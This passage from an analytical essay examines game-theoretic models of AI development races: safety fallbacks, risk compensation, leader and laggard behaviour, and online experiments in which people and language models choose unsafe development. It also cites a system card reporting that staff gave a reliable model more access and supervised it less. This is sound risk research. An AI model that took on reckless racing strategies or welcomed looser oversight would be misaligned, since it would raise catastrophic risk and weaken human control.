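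### How much people compensate in practice

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the first American car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices from 1966. As he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he found that the rules led to more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. He now calls the study "a primitive piece of work". He thinks critics accept that drivers respond to safety devices but disagree about how much.

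Later work mostly finds a smaller response. In *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract of a study of seat-belt laws across the United States, which found that wearing belts reduces total traffic deaths, though by less than earlier estimates suggested. Results for helmets vary. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another in which men but not women rode faster with a helmet, and a third in which motorcyclists who wore helmets tended to speed.

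Professional racing is a closer comparison than ordinary driving because the drivers are competing. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they estimated that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Injuries still fell overall because the extra recklessness offset only part of the gain, as Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

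Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. This is closer to a technology race, where people who gain nothing from a racer's boldness share the danger, but it is still far from the kind of reversal in the model. The evidence from cars makes partial compensation likely but gives little support for expecting safety measures to raise total harm.

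*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether racers respond to the level of risk at all. The experiment paired people online, each playing a company in a simulated AI race. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won a prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this rose the more often it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum that varied between groups.

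Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% didn't significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. Their opponent's previous move predicted their choices better. If real racers are this insensitive to risk, making a technology safer won't lead them to take much more risk, so safety research will mostly have its direct effect of reducing danger. But making the technology more dangerous won't restrain them much either. The experiment is a limited test of the model, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and nobody could choose to wait. Fernández Domingos and Han also found the link with the opponent's moves in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance.

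AI developers have described something like compensation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, and people used it more autonomously. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that because the model had proved so reliable, staff often gave it more access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models.

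The system card, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, compares this to mountaineering, where a careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. The comparison fits the idea of compensation well, but the case can't show how large the effect was, because the model's capability and reliability rose together and either could have led staff to hand over more work. The case also doesn't show that competition was the cause, since a company with no rivals would also be glad to supervise a reliable system less.

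The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) uses another climber to make a more drastic argument. Chalk helps her grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall does more damage. If an AI system is bound to fail, and failure is worse the more powerful the system has become, then a measure that merely postpones the failure does harm. This argument holds even if no racer changes its behaviour, but only if failure is inevitable. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a racer that waits long enough can master the technology completely, so postponing a disaster may prevent it. However, the model treats every disaster as equally bad. If a disaster with the strongest version would do more damage than one with the weaker version, a safety improvement that tempts racers from the weaker version to the strongest does more harm than the percentages here suggest.

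## Does having a weaker fallback lower the chance of catastrophe?

Having a weaker version to fall back on cannot hurt a developer working alone, who can leave it unused. But in a race, the rival also has a fallback and may use it. That possibility may lead both developers to act more boldly, so the fallbacks can leave both worse off even if neither is ever used.

One way to measure the effect is to take the weaker version away from both racers, so that they can only wait or deploy the strongest version, and see how the total disaster risk changes. Stafford and colleagues don't make this comparison, because a racer at level 2 in their model always has the weaker version. The figures in this section are new calculations from the rules of their published model, all for two racers tied at level 2 who learn very slowly. Each total in the table is for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest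 risk, which is also the paper's practice.

| What the fallback does | Risk of one attempt, strongest version | Risk of one attempt, weaker version | Total risk without the fallback | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces waiting | 25% | 5% | 0% (both wait) | 10% (both deploy the weaker version) |
| Ends waiting but goes unused | 18% | 5% | 0% (both wait) | 19% (both deploy the strongest version) |
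| Replaces the strongest version | 16.5% | 0.5% | 27.5% (both deploy the strongest version) | 1.7% (both deploy the weaker version) |

Enmity is 0.3 in the first two rows and 0.6 in the third, which also describes a different technology.

### A fallback that replaces waiting

The first row is the example from the earlier sections, in which only the weaker version tempts the racers to stop waiting. Without that version, both would wait until one of them mastered the technology. The weaker version therefore accounts for the whole 10% risk of disaster, and both racers would be better off without it.

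The racers would not gain if only one of them gave up the weaker version. Suppose one renounces it on principle, leaving itself a choice between standing aside and deploying the strongest version. The other won't wait, because it still prefers deploying the weaker version. If it does so, the racer that renounced the weaker version expects −0.370 from standing aside and −0.266 from deploying the strongest version, so it deploys the strongest. Its rival then does better by matching it (−0.374) than by staying with the weaker version (−0.474). The only stable pair of fixed plans is for both to deploy the strongest version, which raises the total risk from 10% to 26%.

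### A fallback that nobody uses

If the strongest version's risk is 18% instead of 25%, the racers can still wait as long as they have no fallback. Trying the strongest version once would be worth −0.188, which is worse than the −0.150 a racer expects from waiting.

As the previous section showed, a weaker version with a 5% risk ends the waiting but isn't safe enough to keep the racers from moving up to the strongest one. Once both have moved up, neither gains by dropping back, since doing so for one period would lower a racer's expected value from −0.311 to −0.421. Staying with the strongest version is the only plan that both will keep to, and it carries a 19% chance of disaster.

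The strongest version stays equally dangerous, but a racer has less to lose by trying it once its rival has stopped waiting. The existence of the weaker version is enough to make the racers try the strongest one, even though nobody ends up using the weaker version.

With these values for enmity and for the other chances, the effect of the fallback depends on the strongest version's risk as follows:

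- Below about 14%, the racers deploy the strongest version with or without a fallback, so it changes nothing.
- Between about 14% and 22%, it raises the total risk from zero to somewhere between 15% and 23%.
- Above 22%, it raises the total from zero to 10%.

There is no level at which this particular fallback helps.

### A fallback that replaces the strongest version

A fallback can also prevent most of the danger if the technology is different, as in the third row. There, one attempt with the strongest version wins 43.5% of the time, causes a disaster 16.5% of the time and settles nothing 40% of the time. The weaker version wins only 29.5% of the time, but it causes a disaster just 0.5% of the time and settles nothing the other 70%. Losing also matters more, because enmity is 0.6. The next table shows what a racer expects if it departs for one period from a plan both racers have settled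 on.

| What this racer does now | Both plan to wait | Both plan to deploy the weaker version | Both plan to deploy the strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | −0.300 | −0.400 | −0.623 |
| Deploys the weaker version | −0.215 | −0.312 | −0.566 |
| Deploys the strongest version | −0.285 | −0.325 | −0.493 |

The table without its middle row and middle column shows the race without the fallback. A racer then does worse by holding back (−0.300) than by trying the strongest version (−0.285). The only stable outcome is that both racers deploy the strongest version, which ends in disaster 27.5% of the time.

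If the weaker version is available again, the racers can also settle on both deploying it. Each then expects a payoff of −0.312, up from −0.493, and neither gains by switching to the strongest version for one period, which would lower its payoff to −0.325. The total risk of catastrophe falls to 1.7%.

A racer who is waiting would switch to the strongest version, but a racer deploying the weaker version wouldn't, because an attempt with the strongest version has a 40% chance of settling nothing. If the rival is waiting, a failed attempt does the racer little harm, since the race is as even as it was before. If the rival is deploying the weaker version, a failed attempt gives the rival a turn. The racer's prospects after a failure are then −0.400 instead of −0.300, which is enough to make the strongest version not worth trying. In the first two rows, the strongest version fails harmlessly only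 5% of the time, so this hardly matters there.

Such a rescue happens only under narrow conditions. With the third row's other numbers, the strongest version's risk must be between about 15.2% and 18%. Below that range, the racers deploy the strongest version anyway. Above it, they could have waited without the fallback, so having one adds 1.7 percentage points of risk. The weaker version must also be very safe. When the strongest version's risk is 16.5%, the racers stay with the weaker one only if its risk is below about 1.4%.

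Even a perfectly safe fallback would help only over a limited range of values of δ0, the strongest version's risk. The width of that range is

(*e*/2) × σ2 × (1 − σ1).

This is 3.6 percentage points with the numbers in the third row and less than half a point with those in the first two. It is wider when losing matters more, when the strongest version often fails harmlessly, and when the weaker version is likely to settle the race. It stays below 12.5 points however high the enmity is.

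### What decides between help and harm

Whether a fallback can help depends first on whether the strongest version's total risk is at least half the enmity, *e*/2. If it is, the racers could have waited without a fallback, at no risk. Adding a fallback then either does harm or, if its own total risk is also at least *e*/2, makes no difference. If the strongest version's total risk is below *e*/2, the racers could not have waited, and a fallback either lowers the risk or makes no difference. The first two rows are examples of the first case, with totals of 26% and 19% against a threshold of 15%. The third row is an example of the second, with a total of 27.5% against a threshold of 30%.

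The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar threshold with a simpler argument. It considers two sides that can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If the chance of disaster is high enough, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can catch a hare alone. Each side then wants to pause if the other will, and to build if the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by building whatever the other did, although both would prefer that neither built. The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. It is 50% if the two are equal, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

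Stafford and colleagues' model fits this formula once the payoffs are measured relative to what a racer gets by waiting. With enmity at 0.3, disaster is then about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, which gives the same 15%. The post's threshold, unlike the model's, doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nothing happens if both sides pause. In the model, somebody eventually wins even if both wait, so the worse losing is for a racer, the more reason it has to act early.

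A pause can hold without enforcement only if every version the racers could deploy, including the safest, is above the threshold for a stable pause. The post concludes that if the race is a stag hunt, a treaty against building doesn't strictly need enforcement, because neither side wants to break it once it is sure of the other, and that "the hard part is verification and assurance." That is right when the only choice is to build or to pause, but it can fail when a weaker version is available. In the first row of the opening table, the strongest version is dangerous enough for a stable pause, but the weaker one isn't. The racers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma between waiting and deploying the weaker version, and being sure of the other's intentions no longer helps.

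In the third row, the fallback has the opposite effect. It replaces a prisoner's dilemma between waiting and releasing the strongest version with a stag hunt between releasing the weaker version and releasing the strongest one, so the racers have something they can profitably agree on.

### Which equilibrium the racers reach

These comparisons assume that the racers find the least dangerous equilibrium. In all three examples, it is also an equilibrium for both racers to deploy the strongest version, with or without the fallback. Racers who expect the worst of each other will therefore face a total risk of 26%, 19% or 27.5%, even with the fallback. The fallback can give them a better plan, but they still have to agree on it.

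A plan is harder to agree on when each racer must be surer that its rival will follow it. In game theory, the "basin of attraction" of cooperation is the range of beliefs about a rival's behavior for which cooperating is the better choice. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), a laboratory study built around the stag hunt, explains that cooperation is "risk dominant" when this range covers more than half of all possible beliefs. A racer that thinks its rival is equally likely to cooperate or not should then cooperate.

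The table below gives the confidence a racer needs if each racer must pick one option and keep to it until the race ends. The last row adds a fourth example, which is the same as the third except that the strongest version's risk is raised to 20%.

| Risk of one attempt (strongest, weaker) | Confidence needed to wait, without the fallback | Confidence needed to deploy the weaker version, with it |
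|---|---|---|
| 25%, 5% | 49% | 77% |
| 18%, 5% | 75% | No level is enough |
| 16.5%, 0.5% | No level is enough | 85% |
| 20%, 0.5% | 86% | 55% |

In the first row, the fallback does more harm than the earlier comparison suggested. It raises the lowest possible risk from zero to 10%, and it also raises how sure a racer must be of its rival's restraint to hold back, from 49% to 77%. If neither racer had a fallback, one that was 60% sure its rival would wait would also wait. If both have a fallback, a racer that is 60% sure its rival will stay with the weaker version deploys the strongest version.

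The second and third rows make the effects of a fallback look smaller. At 18%, the fallback removes a safe outcome, but the racers could have reached that outcome only with 75% confidence in each other. Otherwise they would have deployed the strongest version anyway. At 16.5%, the fallback can lower the risk from 27.5% to 1.7%, but only if the racers are at least 85% sure of each other. Bitter rivals, with enmity at 0.6, seem unlikely to trust each other that much.

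The last row is the best argument for a fallback, because deploying the weaker version takes less trust than waiting. A racer must be 86% sure of its rival's restraint to wait, but only 55% sure to deploy the weaker version. Without a fallback, two racers who are each 70% sure would deploy the strongest version, with a 33% chance of disaster. With one, they would deploy the weaker version. Misplaced trust harms a racer less here if it deploys the weaker version than if it waits, because it still gets a turn if the rival's attempt doesn't end the race. The fallback does raise the lowest possible risk from zero, when both racers wait, to 1.7%. But a very safe fallback can be worth having as insurance, even where racers who trusted each other completely would be slightly better off without it.

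There is some reason to expect racers to end up at the risk-dominant outcome, whether or not it is the better one. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a population of AI developers in which successful strategies spread. Developers who ignore safety move *s* times as fast but risk a disaster. When that risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), everyone would be better off if all were safe, yet ignoring safety is risk-dominant. If ignoring safety makes developers 50% faster, the range is 33% to 78%. If racers in the model of Stafford and colleagues were also drawn to the risk-dominant plan, those with a fallback would deploy the strongest version in every row of the last table. Without a fallback, they would wait in the first row, where waiting is only narrowly risk-dominant.

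A single racer usually can't escape the dangerous equilibrium by switching first. In the third example, a racer that switches to the weaker version for one period while its rival continues with the strongest lowers its own expected payoff from −0.493 to −0.566. Fudenberg and Koh find the same obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in a range of risk where racing and pacing are both equilibria. In their example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival is also willing to pace itself, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival races regardless, the firm has given up its lead for a brief respite and earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing at once. Letting firms see each other's internal progress sooner makes pacing easier to sustain, but both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay in seeing that progress.

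The amount of trust required varies widely between models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the values used in their charts, and an average of two time units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, their formulas give three zones:

- Below about 9% confidence that the rival is rational, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
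- Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both possible.
- Above 17%, stopping first can pay, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited and falls quickly as trust grows.

These figures are far below 77% or 85% because, in that model, racing forever is certain to cause disaster, whereas a firm that stops keeps its profits from the technology it already has. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will follow. In the tied race, disaster is far from certain, and a racer that holds back against a reckless rival will probably lose.

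Faster news about the rival doesn't always help either. It lets a firm wait to see the rival stop before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at some levels of trust, faster monitoring first eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together, and makes stopping first worthwhile only once monitoring is much faster.

The online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives a further hint about which equilibrium people reach. Players' measured attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis included earlier moves and positions in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that early aggressive moves, the opponent's responses and the players' positions may reinforce one another. If developers behave similarly, whether they settle on the weaker version will depend heavily on what each deploys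 first.

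## Who is more reckless, the leader or the laggard?

Stafford and colleagues find that a racer that falls behind may become more cautious or more reckless. If it can tolerate losing, or its technology is unlikely to work, it holds back unless it catches up. If it dreads losing and has some chance of success, it gambles immediately, which makes the race far more dangerous than if the racers were tied. They compare this to runners near the finish. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner who is slightly behind can still win only by cheating.

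### Why the laggard has no safer version

The weaker version from a leader at knowledge level 2 is only as capable as the strongest version from a laggard at level 1, but it carries the partial risk δ1 instead of the laggard's full risk δ0. The two attempts are equally likely to settle the race, but the laggard's is more likely to end in disaster and less likely to end in victory. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader is using a different, more sophisticated design.

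One of the paper's charts compares a race that has a leader with a tied one. It sets δ0 at 0.11, δ1 at 0.01, σ2 at 0.75 and the chance of progress, α, at 0.01. The chart varies σ1, and the example here sets it at 0.86. A single attempt then has these chances:

| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, strongest version | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Leader, weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
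| Laggard, its only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |

The laggard's attempt has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, but with enmity at 0.9, the laggard still makes it. If it stood aside while the leader kept deploying the weaker version, it would almost certainly lose, and its expected payoff would be −0.88. Compared with that, a disaster would lower its payoff by only 0.12, while a win would raise it by 0.88. The possible gain is more than seven times the possible loss, so the attempt is worthwhile for the laggard even though a disaster is nearly four times as likely as a win.

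With enmity at 0.5, the same laggard holds back. It expects a payoff of −0.52 from standing aside, so a disaster would leave it 0.48 worse off and a win would leave it 0.52 better off. The possible loss and gain are nearly equal, but an attempt to win is much more likely to end in disaster than in a win.

### When a tie is safer than a gap

Proposition 2 of the paper turns this into a general rule. It uses what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, 1 − σ1, which is the chance that an attempt at capability 1 settles the race one way or the other. Multiplying this by enmity gives three regions:

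- If *e*(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, the total disaster risk is zero whether or not the racers are tied.
- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ (tau), a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If it is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.

The proposition puts τ between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, which is between 0.02 and 0.15 with the chart's values. Solving for the laggard's best choice gives a τ of about 0.11, close to δ0. A racer that is nearly sure to lose expects a loss of about *e*, and an attempt has a 1 − σ1 chance of avoiding that loss but a δ0 chance of disaster.

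The chart shows only which state is safer. The risks below follow from the model's rules, with low-tech performance at 14%.

| Enmity | *e*(1 − σ1) | Leader | Laggard | Total risk with a gap | Total risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Weaker version | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Weaker version | Its only version | 41% | 6.8% |

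In the middle row, the tie is riskier by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both racers deploy the weaker version in a tie, while only the leader does in a gap. This adds little risk when progress is slow, but more when it is faster. In the earlier example with enmity at 0.3, α at 0.25 and a full risk of 25%, the total risk is 4% with a gap and almost 9% in a tie. When a tie is riskier, it adds a few percentage points of risk, far fewer than the 34 that a gap adds in the bottom row.

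In the laggard's decision, high enmity can partly make up for poor technology, and good technology can partly make up for lower enmity. With the chart's values, the laggard never deploys if enmity is below about 0.74, however well its technology works. It also never deploys if low-tech performance is below about 11.4%, however much it dreads losing. Even the most capable laggard wins at most 4% of its attempts, because the model's restrictions on its parameters keep low-tech performance between 11% and 15% in this chart.

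The proposition guarantees this pattern only when δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate and progress is either very slow or very fast. Stafford and colleagues report that in their computations, a tie was at least as safe as a gap over a much wider range of conditions, provided enmity and low-tech performance were high enough. They also found a special case in which a tie is safer even though both racers always deploy their strongest versions. If δ0 and δ1 are both low, a laggard that catches up makes it more likely that somebody wins or masters the technology before a disaster.

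### Why the leader may rush as well

A leader facing a reckless laggard has an extra reason to hurry, because winning would also prevent the laggard from causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it expects to be worse off if it waits.

The effect is easiest to see when the full risk is 25% and the other values are those used earlier for the chart with enmity at 0.6. The laggard's only version then has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and a 25% chance of winning. If the laggard did not deploy, the leader would deploy the weaker version, and the total risk would be about 10%. But the laggard is willing to gamble, so the leader expects −0.40 from deploying the weaker version once and −0.28 from deploying the strongest. It therefore deploys the strongest, and the total risk rises to 27%.

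About 95% of the disasters in that race come from the leader's attempts, because the more capable version goes first and usually decides the outcome. But the leader would have been careful if the laggard had been, so causing most of the disasters doesn't make it the more reckless one. Once the laggard has decided to gamble, the leader's boldness adds no danger. If the leader kept to the weaker version, the total chance of disaster would be slightly higher, at about 28%, because the laggard would get more turns.

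A leader doesn't always respond this way. In the 41% race, the leader's strongest version wins only one percentage point more often than its weaker one but is eleven times as likely to cause a disaster, so the leader stays with the weaker version and accepts the danger from the laggard.

### Races with more than two racers

Stafford and colleagues report that both propositions still hold with more than two racers. With three, the safest arrangement depends on the same two quantities:

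- When enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement.
- When both are high, a three-way tie is.
- In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

These results compare positions within a race of fixed size, so they don't show whether adding a racer makes a race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suspect that it does when the racers are level, because each is less likely to be the one who finishes safely. The waiting condition from the two-racer example supports this. If *n* tied racers all wait, each loses with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so they keep waiting only if the weaker version's total risk is at least *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *e* is enmity. If that risk is 10%, the highest enmity at which they keep waiting is 0.2 for two racers, 0.15 for three and 0.125 for five.

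Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite result. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if anyone goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the boldest player's choice affects the danger, so a more cautious player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally bold, even if some care much more about winning than others. The player that values winning most determines how bold they can all be. No player starts out behind, so the model has no laggard in the sense used here, but it suggests that one reckless player can make all the others equally reckless.

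Extra players reduce the pressure in Polborn's model because a small increase in boldness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more of them. The gain from it is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Two players are therefore the worst case, provided that winning matters little compared with catastrophe. On the enmity scale, two players are worse than three only when *e* is below 0.5, and among more bitter rivals a third player adds to the pressure.

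In two models published in 2026, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and that part shrinks as companies are added. Each company then races harder if the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of companies. If every company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

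Much of the disagreement depends on whether each new racer adds a new chance of disaster. In Polborn's 2025 model it doesn't, because disaster comes from crossing a threshold that all racers share. If four companies have gone as far as they dare without crossing it, a fifth can safely go equally far. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, every attempt carries a separate risk. Accidents in handling and operation seem closer to separate risks, while a flaw common to every system of a certain power would be closer to a shared threshold. The advice to welcome more competitors is safe only if shared-threshold dangers dominate.

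### People who fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han provide the most direct evidence on how people behave when they are behind. Their online experiment, described earlier, lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The prize for finishing ahead was 100 units, worth £2.

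The winner's chance of losing everything rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both higher maximums.

The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the result depends on how the analysis treats earlier moves. In the most detailed version, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe development next. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out the player's opening move (p = 0.113).

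The association reverses for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The published coefficients together imply that each step ahead went with roughly 20% higher odds of these players choosing it again. In a simpler analysis that estimates one effect of position for all players, leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Part of this pattern arises because unsafe development is how a player gets ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had also not planned to test the effect of position.

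Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret as the gamble in the model, because only a winner bears the built-up risk. A player that expects to lose can choose unsafe development, earn more every round and never face the penalty. Staying behind can even be the best plan. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses unsafe development. A player that does the same ties, faces the penalty and expects to earn 6.8 units. A player that chooses safe development once and unsafe development from then on stays half a step behind, avoids the penalty and expects to earn 16.6.

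In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard is reckless because it has little left to lose, even though its attempt may cause a disaster that harms it as much as its rival. In the experiment, by contrast, a player who is behind may be reckless because they have nothing at risk.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and compared seven of them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies, so a model with an average close to the human one did not necessarily play as people did.

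The most useful results on the effect of position come from races among three to five copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues ran these races with two small OpenAI models and recorded how often each model chose unsafe development from each position. Players tied for first place count as leaders.

| Model | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

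GPT-5-nano fits the claim that racers take more risk when they are behind, while position makes almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano. Even GPT-5-nano's pattern depends on the prompt. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, leaders chose unsafe development 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because players that often choose unsafe development move ahead and keep making the same choice, so leaders look reckless even if being ahead has no effect on them. The study did not assign positions at random, so the data cannot rule out that being ahead also makes players take more risk.

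The number of racers had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of the effect of adding competitors.

Language models may also not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. That result doesn't directly apply to the other models, but a player that loses track of the race can't respond sensibly to being behind.

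The same study reanalysed the human data and confirmed that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices. The move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, compared with 14% for the gap between the players.

Neither study tests the central mechanism in Stafford and colleagues' model, in which the laggard is dangerous because it lacks the leader's safer option. Both studies have players choose between slow, safe development and fast, risky development, rather than between a weaker and a stronger product. A player that falls behind has the same two options as its rival, at the same risk. The experiments make it plausible that some players take more risk when they are behind, but they don't measure how much more dangerous a race becomes when the laggard has no safe version to deploy. To test that, an experiment would have to give the player with less knowledge a higher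 risk for the same capability, and make a disaster cost both players their earnings.

### Should outsiders change the gap?

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries could do if, for example, the United States and China grew more hostile while one of them led in autonomous weapons. According to the model, the world might be safer if other countries helped the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or helped the leader get further ahead, so that the laggard gave up.

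With enmity at 0.9 in the example above, bringing the laggard level with the leader would cut the total risk from 41% to 7%. But partial help can increase the risk. If outsiders improved only the less advanced technology, raising low-tech performance from 12% to 14%, the laggard's chance of winning with one attempt would rise from 1% to 3%. That would be enough to make it start gambling, and the total risk would jump from about 8% to 41%. Stafford and colleagues give the same warning about espionage. Stolen secrets may calm a frustrated laggard by bringing it level with the leader, or they may make a harmless laggard capable. A leader that expects to lose its secrets also has reason to exploit its advantage while it lasts.

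Helping the leader works less well in this example, because the laggard is already gambling and the race will probably end soon. Suppose outsiders raised the leader's chance of mastering the technology from 1% to 25% a period, but the laggard's stayed at 1%. The laggard would still prefer to gamble, and the total risk would be about 25%. A wider lead makes the race safe only if it persuades the laggard to stop or lets the leader finish almost at once.

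Gan's model gives another argument for closing the gap. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The companies would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In Gan's calibration, the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists would grow from 18 months to 69. Gan notes that real open releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

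It may be more realistic for the leader to share discoveries in exchange for something than to give them away. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

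Not all the related models suggest that policymakers should focus on the laggard. The forum post *information in risky technology races* argues that if the losers of a race can cause a disaster, policymakers should shift their attention from the less capable racers to the more capable ones, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. The post also cautions against relying heavily on any single model, including its own.

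For a similar reason, Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to narrow or widen gaps. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying.

The example supports that preference. Lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.75 would stop the laggard from gambling and cut the total risk from 41% to 7%, as much as helping the laggard draw level would. Lowering enmity would not give anyone a dangerous technology, and outsiders could do it without knowing which side of τ the race is on. Helping the laggard catch up would remove most of the danger if it was about to gamble, but might add to the danger if it was content to wait. Less enmity never raises the risk in this model, so outsiders who misjudged the laggard's intentions would waste their effort but do no harm.

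## Do the results survive when the assumptions change?

The results so far depend on how Stafford and colleagues model the danger. In their main model, a disaster harms both racers, waiting is safe and eventually leads to a technology that never fails, and each racer knows how much its rival knows. They also relax the first two assumptions, and other models change the rest.

### Harm that falls only on the deployer

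A failed deployment often does most of its harm to the state that tried it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the US military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They find that both their propositions still hold in such cases. Making the strongest version safer can still raise the total risk, and a tie can still be safer or more dangerous than a gap. But a racer no longer has any reason to deploy early to stop its rival from causing a disaster.

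In the tied example from earlier sections, suppose a racer that causes a disaster still loses 1, but its rival escapes unharmed and counts as the winner. (This rule and the figures that follow from it are a new calculation, not the paper's.) A racer is just as tempted to stop waiting as before, because while its rival waits, the only disaster it can suffer is one it causes itself. The weaker version therefore still ends the waiting.

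After that, the racers are more careful. If both deploy the weaker version, each expects −0.185, and trying the strongest version once would lower this to −0.261. They would abandon the weaker version only if the strongest version's risk fell below about 17%, instead of 22%.

The more dangerous equilibrium also disappears. With shared harm, a racer whose rival deployed the strongest version did best by matching it. With private harm, the racer expects −0.242 from matching and −0.219 from deploying the weaker version, because a quarter of the time the rival goes first and ruins itself. Deploying the weaker version is therefore the best choice whatever the rival plans to do, so the racers no longer have to trust each other to settle on it.

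### A technology that never becomes safe

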